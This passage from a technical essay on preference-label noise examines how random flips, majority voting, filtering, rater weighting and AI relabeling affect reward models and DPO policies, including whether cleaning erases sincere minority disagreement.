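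Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements that a person with a certain trait would or wouldn't make. For one trait, a desire to remove safety precautions, the two clusters of statements were closer together than for another trait, and accuracy fell at lower flip rates. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and was more robust to noise, while a smaller model was less robust.

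Reward models can also remain fairly accurate under heavy noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. With only two possible labels, this would be a flip rate of 25%. Scores on safety questions held up well, perhaps because those questions have clearer right answers.

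A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers only weakly predicts what happens under strong optimization, which depends on the few answers with the highest scores. In one set of clean-label runs by Coste and colleagues, the reward model with the worst validation loss avoided overoptimization, while others with lower losses did not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the amount of data to optimization more directly. They prove that the average gain in gold score can't exceed

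$$v\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2cM)\}}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of gold scores, $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $c$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. At first, moving further from the reference policy raises the limit. Once $K$ reaches $\log(1+2cM)$, the data is the bottleneck, and further optimization risks exploiting the proxy. The proof assumes that gold scores follow a bell curve and are independent of one another.

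Combining this with the result from Im and Li gives a rough estimate of the effect of label noise. If flipping 25% of labels makes 46,000 labels only as useful as 11,500 clean ones, the highest achievable gain falls by about 7%. The KL divergence at which data becomes the bottleneck falls by $\log 4$, or about 1.4. In best-of-n sampling, data then becomes the bottleneck at about a quarter as many answers. A developer who doesn't know about the noise and keeps $n$ the same will therefore optimize too far. This would explain why proxies with noisier labels and proxies with less data both overoptimized more.

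### Random flips and honest disagreement

The gold-model set-up leaves out sincere disagreement between raters. A gold model gives each answer one score, so one answer in each pair is better unless the scores tie, and every flipped label is an error. No flipped label comes from a person who sincerely likes long answers, so nothing is lost when a policy ignores those labels. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences vary more than a model's.

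They partly addressed this by having GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, compare answers in place of a gold model. The model trained with ordinary PPO won 50.8% of comparisons with the starting model after 79 training steps but only 46.8% after 158, even though its proxy score kept rising. So overoptimization doesn't depend on using a gold reward model, but this test had no added noise and still relied on a single judge.

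*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that real disagreement is also more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uniform flips, by contrast, are just as likely on pairs with an obvious winner, where a wrong label damages the ranking most.

Coste and colleagues and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* both trained their reward models for five passes, which gives a model more opportunity to memorize flipped labels. Memorized flips do little to limit the model's confidence and still cause errors, so these experiments may make noise look worse than it would with a single pass. Dai and colleagues trained their proxies for two passes in their main experiments.

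Aouad and colleagues avoided two of these problems. They trained for a single pass, and they drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, so labels flipped more often for pairs with similar gold scores. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their largest dataset had 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Overall, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

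With noisy labels, the peak gold score still grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy in best-of-n sampling, this rule explained 95.1% of the variation with noisy labels and 99.2% with clean ones. The researchers suggest that the pattern takes more comparisons to become clear when labels are noisy. In their theory, the upper limit is the same with and without noise.

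In principle, labels like these, like honest disagreement, help to show how much better one answer is than another. But the researchers measured each proxy at the optimization strength that gave the highest gold score, which cancels any benefit from smaller score gaps. The scaling rule also describes the height of that peak rather than how quickly quality falls with further optimization, where smaller gaps would matter most.

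Real votes had the opposite effect in the experiment by Fang and colleagues, where policies degraded less when the reward model's labels kept the disagreement. That may only reflect smaller score gaps, but it could also matter that real votes, unlike random flips, carry accurate information about how people see a pair. When one rater in four prefers the long necklace answer, a reward model can learn from that vote without ranking the answers any less accurately.

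## Does cleaning the labels raise the risk?

Cleaning preference labels can make a model far more confident than its raters were. Yet most experiments that trained policies on cleaned labels produced better policies, at least as scored by an AI judge or a second reward model. Most of those experiments didn't test for the harm that overconfidence would cause.

"Cleaning" can mean several operations. The table shows what each would do to a large group of similar pairs on which 70% of the labels favor answer A and 30% favor answer B.

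| Operation | What developers do | Labels favoring A afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting slips | Recheck labels and fix misreadings | 75%, if one label in ten was an accidental flip |
| Majority voting | Collect three labels per pair and keep the winner | 78% |
| Dropping contested pairs | Collect three labels per pair and keep only unanimous pairs | 93% |
| Flipping suspect labels | Reverse the labels that a model disputes | 100%, if the model always favors A |
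| Weighting raters | Give reliable raters' votes more weight | Depends on which raters count as reliable |
| Relabeling | Replace the labels with an AI judge's verdicts | 100%, if the judge always favors A |

Correcting careless mistakes is the only cleaning operation meant to recover the share of raters who would choose A after reading carefully, while the others are meant to pick a single winning response.

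### Three raters and a 70% preference

The figures for majority voting and for dropping contested pairs assume that three independent raters label each pair and that each has a 70% chance of preferring A. All three choose A on $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$ of pairs, and all three choose B on $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. A wins two to one on another 44.1%, so majority voting records a win for A on 78.4% of pairs. If developers keep only the unanimous pairs, 37% of all pairs remain, and A wins 92.7% of those (34.3/37.0).

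| Labels used | Pairs kept | Labels favoring A | Log-odds | Policy chooses A, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 78.4% | 1.29 | 93% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 37% | 92.7% | 2.54 | 99.4% |

The last column is for DPO's ideal optimum, with a reference policy that writes A and B equally often. Dropping contested pairs cubes the odds and so triples the log-odds, which changes the ideal policy as much as dividing $\beta$ by three. A developer who chose $\beta = 0.5$ for the raw labels is in effect using about 0.17 after filtering.

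This also suggests raising $\beta$ as a remedy. With three raters, the filter triples the log-odds at every preference probability, so tripling $\beta$ would cancel this effect exactly. Majority voting multiplies the log-odds by 1.5 near an even split and by almost 2 near unanimity, so a larger $\beta$ cancels the effect only roughly. If flipping or relabeling leaves no labels for B, no value of $\beta$ can recover the minority preference.

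The calculation assumes that the model pools similar pairs instead of memorizing each one, that training reaches the optimum, and that the 70% applies to every pair in the group. The last assumption matters a lot. If raters all prefer A on 40% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, the overall share is still 70%, but majority voting does not change it, because the majority of three random choices is as random as one. Dropping contested pairs raises the share to 86%, mainly by removing pairs on which nobody had a preference. Greater confidence about the remaining pairs is then largely justified.

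The effect grows with the number of raters. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes simple linear classifiers trained on labels from $m$ raters. When their model describes the raters correctly, training on every label gives scores of the right size, while training on majority votes inflates them by a factor that grows with $\sqrt{m}$. Keeping only pairs with unanimous labels inflates them in proportion to $m$. With five raters, this would multiply the log-odds by five and keep only 17% of the pairs in the example.

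Cheng and colleagues also found that majority voting has an advantage when the model's assumptions about how raters make mistakes are wrong. Adding raters then keeps improving the model's ranking if it trains on majority votes, but stops improving it if it trains on all the labels. Developers who can't model their raters well may therefore get a better ranking from majority votes, but with exaggerated confidence.

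### Removing and flipping labels in PrefCleanBench

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) made the broadest comparison of automated cleaning, using PrefCleanBench to test 13 methods on four datasets. In the main experiment, they trained Llama3-8B with DPO for one pass over each cleaned dataset, with $\beta = 0.1$. They then scored the policy's answers with a gold reward model that had no part in the cleaning.

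The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models. If more than half of them gave the recorded loser a higher score than the winner, the method removed the pair. A variant kept the pair and flipped its label. The table gives the average gold reward:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
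| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removal helped on all four datasets. Flipping the same labels always did worse than removal, and it halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. If the committee had only been finding reversed labels, flipping should have worked at least as well as removal, since it corrects the error and keeps the example.

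Yeh and Li read 50 of the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and 50 that the committee accepted. Many of the disputed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Reversing the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the disputed labels were already correct.

Better prompts therefore account for some of the gain. Another method in the benchmark did not use the labels and kept the 6,000 prompts with the most descriptive tags, a rough measure of complexity. On Anthropic-HH, which has 160,800 training pairs, it raised the reward to 6.72, a gain more than half as large as the committee's. Cleaning also affected an earlier stage of training, in which each model learned to imitate the winning answers in the same dataset. Removing bad pairs gave the model better answers to imitate.

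The committee's method raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset. The exceptions were HelpSteer2 with CPO, where the reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31, and PKU-SafeRLHF with KTO, where it fell from 3.83 to 3.37. CPO and KTO are alternatives to DPO. With four other base models, cleaning lowered the reward in 5 of 16 cases, usually by a small amount.

One result is hard to explain. When the researchers removed only the pairs whose labels all six reward models contradicted, the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 6.32 to 3.27, even though removing a larger set that included those pairs had raised it to 8.48. Two other gold models also gave the policy low scores, so the choice of judge probably didn't cause the drop. Either training varies a good deal from run to run, or the outcome depends on something other than the number of bad labels.

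The gold model may also have favored the cleaned policies because it shares the committee's preferences. Yeh and Li chose the committee from the RewardBench leaderboard. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), 16 of the top 20 models there used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. If the gold model and the committee both overrate some style, removing the votes against that style will look like an improvement.

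If cleaning hurts DPO by removing a useful restraint, it should help IPO more, because IPO's target stays finite even for unanimous pairs. In the benchmark, removing disputed pairs raised the reward by about the same amount for both, averaging 0.98 for DPO and 0.95 for IPO across the four datasets. This is indirect and weak evidence against the idea that the lost restraint hurts DPO, since a single pass through the data may be too short for the difference between the two losses to matter.

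Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. They couldn't count how many good labels each method discarded, because they had no record of which labels were wrong. They also didn't compare the policies' confidence with the raters' splits, measure how varied the answers were, or optimize harder to see when quality began to fall.

### Weighting raters by reliability

If developers know who supplied each label, they can trust some raters more than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts with a guess at the correct label for each pair, estimates how often each rater matches those guesses, uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until both stabilize.

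Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first chooses A and the other two choose B. If A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the odds in favor of A are now

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.6/0.4)^2} = \frac{9}{2.25} = 4$$

The method would therefore be 80% confident in A, even though B won the vote.

The researchers then give each pair a single hard label and drop the pairs that the method classifies as ties. These make up 29% of pairs on MultiPref and 32% on HelpSteer2, compared with 12% on each under simple vote counting. The researchers also weight each remaining pair by how much its raters agree. In one version, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a three-to-one split among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. Like geometric averaging, these weights slow learning on contested pairs but don't set a finite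 limit on confidence.

With DPO on MultiPref, the method raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 37.5% without the agreement weights and 35.8% without the reliability estimates, so most of the benefit came from choosing different labels and dropping more ties. A second base model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained about one percentage point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost about one point on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

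"Reliability" here means agreement with an estimated consensus. A rater who sincerely likes long answers will seem unreliable if most others prefer short ones. If that rater differs from the consensus often enough, the method will treat their vote for B as evidence for A. The researchers say that the "true preference" they estimate is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer, but the policy trains on it as though it were. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers estimated reliability for each position in its list of ratings, and a single position may combine ratings from several people.

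### Learning from a few trusted labels

Developers can also pay for a small set of carefully checked labels and use it to correct the rest. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of their training data clean and used it to estimate how likely every other label was to be wrong. Their formula for a corrected label is

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, $\mu$ is the chance that a true like became a dislike, and $\nu$ is the chance of the reverse. If both chances are 30%, a like becomes 1.75 and a dislike becomes −0.75. When 70% of people like an answer, the corrected labels average exactly 1, the same as if everyone had liked it. Like robust DPO, the method can therefore erase sincere dissent along with slips.

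The method made the trained policies safer. For a policy based on Qwen3-8B, correcting the reward model raised the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.67 to 0.79. The score rose from 0.29 to 0.52 on a second benchmark and from 0.60 to 0.75 on a third. Estimating a separate error rate for each example worked much better than assuming one rate for the whole dataset.

In these experiments, the researchers added the label errors themselves, so every wrong label had a correct alternative. They trained the policies with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that normalizes scores within each group of sampled answers, which largely cancels the overall size of the score gaps. The experiments are good evidence that removing errors improves a reward model's ranking, but they were unlikely to detect harm from inflated gaps.

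### Letting models choose the labels

Some filters use no trusted labels and remove the labels with the highest loss, which tend to be minority votes. If 70% of labels favor A and the filter removes 20% of the labels, all of them votes for B, the share favoring A rises to 70/80, or 87.5%. The next model trained on these labels will then tend to assign even higher loss to the remaining votes for B.

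In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) call this confirmation bias and try to reduce it by training two reward models that select data for each other. After they flipped 40% of the labels, accuracy on RewardBench was 64.4% for a standard reward model, 67.6% for a model that filtered its own data, and 74.4% for the paired models. But two models can still share a bias, and neither can distinguish a minority vote from a mistake.

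The same researchers trained a reward model on only the half of the data with low and steady losses. On helpfulness, a policy optimized against it with PPO beat the reference answers 40.7% of the time and lost 21.6%. With a reward model trained on the full dataset, the policy won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. PPO is a fairly strong optimizer, so this result is harder to reconcile with the claim than a result from DPO alone. But the researchers compared finished policies and didn't track how quality changed with further optimization.

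*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes relabeling on a much larger scale. People verified a small set of pairs, and AI judges labeled others using similar verified pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the developers had about a million pairs. They then processed tens of millions more without human help, partly by keeping labels that matched the current reward model's preferences and sending the other pairs to the AI judges.

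Under that rule, AI judges check only the votes that disagree with the reward model, and such a vote doesn't count unless a judge agrees with it. If the reward model and the judges all favor short answers, the long necklace answer loses every vote it had.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs had excellent results on the usual benchmarks, averaging 85.8% across seven of them. Adding the pairs that curation had rejected, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6%, so flipping can work when the process for finding wrong labels is good enough. The developers also used their reward models for best-of-n sampling on five tasks with checkable answers. Performance kept improving as $n$ grew, with one exception for a smaller model. This counts against the worry that thoroughly cleaned reward models are easy to exploit. However, best-of-n sampling ignores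 the size of score gaps, and people have little reason to disagree about checkable answers.

AI judges could preserve some disagreement if developers let them express it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and could reply that the answer was hard to say. Every model did so more often when human annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and most often when all three differed. Predicting how annotators will split is harder. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues, who found that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement.

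AI judges are also somewhat less reliable on contested items. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), an AI judge making yes-or-no decisions matched the most common human label 80% of the time when three or four of five annotators agreed, and about 76% when only two did.

### Whose votes disappear

Cleaning matters more when the dissenters have something in common. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied 20,148 social media posts, each labeled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on nearly half of the posts, often about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. They also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and among pairs of raters who split between those two labels, 58% had highlighted mostly the same words. Evidently these raters were responding to the same content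 but had different thresholds for calling it hateful.

The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels, one on vote shares and one with a separate output for each rater. When the classifiers were wrong about posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 71%, 65% and 50%, respectively. Majority voting therefore made the classifier more confident in its mistakes. But keeping the disagreement didn't make it more accurate. On contested posts, the three classifiers were right 58%, 58% and 55% of the time. The researchers suspect that reward models behave similarly but didn't test any.

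Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did train language models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers:

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
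|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Items with full agreement only | −0.039 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety, but the size of the training sets explains some of the difference. Each item had about three ratings, so keeping them all gave roughly three times as many examples. Raters differed on about 85% of items, so requiring full agreement left very few.

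Averaging did much better than majority voting. Dataset size can't explain the difference, since both methods leave one rating per item. Both also hide the raters' disagreement from the model, so averaging's advantage probably comes from using every rater's opinion.

The models trained on all the ratings changed their behavior the most, which doesn't fit the idea that conflicting labels limit how much a policy changes. A fairer test of that idea compares training on the majority rating with training on the first rater's, because the number of items is about the same and only the first rater's labels preserve the overall mix of opinions. The change was smaller with the first rater's labels, as the idea predicts, but only by 0.012.

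Majority voting can also discard answers that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Of the 107 prompts, 79% had more than one answer that at least two of the three raters accepted, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer with majority support.

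This figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice between two answers can't record. The researchers interpret this as a sign that several cultural viewpoints are valid at once, but the figure doesn't show that the choices follow cultural lines. Raters accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support.

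Which groups are outvoted depends on who does the rating. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labeling, concludes that majority votes typically reflect a Western, white and male perspective. In the safety ratings studied in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), the majority labels were closest to the views of women, white people, college graduates and Generation Z, the largest groups among the raters.

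### Removing errors without erasing splits

The same filter can repair one group of labels and distort another. Suppose that on some pairs everyone would prefer A after careful reading, but 15% of labels are slips. On other pairs, 70% of raters sincerely prefer A. With three independent raters per pair, cleaning changes the share of labels favoring A as follows:

| Labels used | Pairs with 15% slips | Pairs with an honest 70% split |
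|---|---|---|
| All three | 85% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 94% | 78% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 99.5% | 93% |
| Raters' considered views | 100% | 70% |

Each cleaning step brings the labels closer to raters' actual views on pairs where a rater made a mistake, but takes them further from those views on pairs where raters really disagree. A developer can't distinguish the two kinds of pair from vote counts alone.

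Tripling $\beta$ after dropping contested pairs would return DPO's ideal policy to where it was before cleaning, for both kinds of pair. It would also cancel the justified increase in confidence on the pairs with slips. But slips would still make up only 0.5% of the training labels for those pairs, instead of 15%. That matters for a large model, which may memorize individual labels instead of averaging over them. In principle, developers could remove most of the errors without pushing the policy harder toward the majority's answer. None of the cleaning experiments described here tested that combination.
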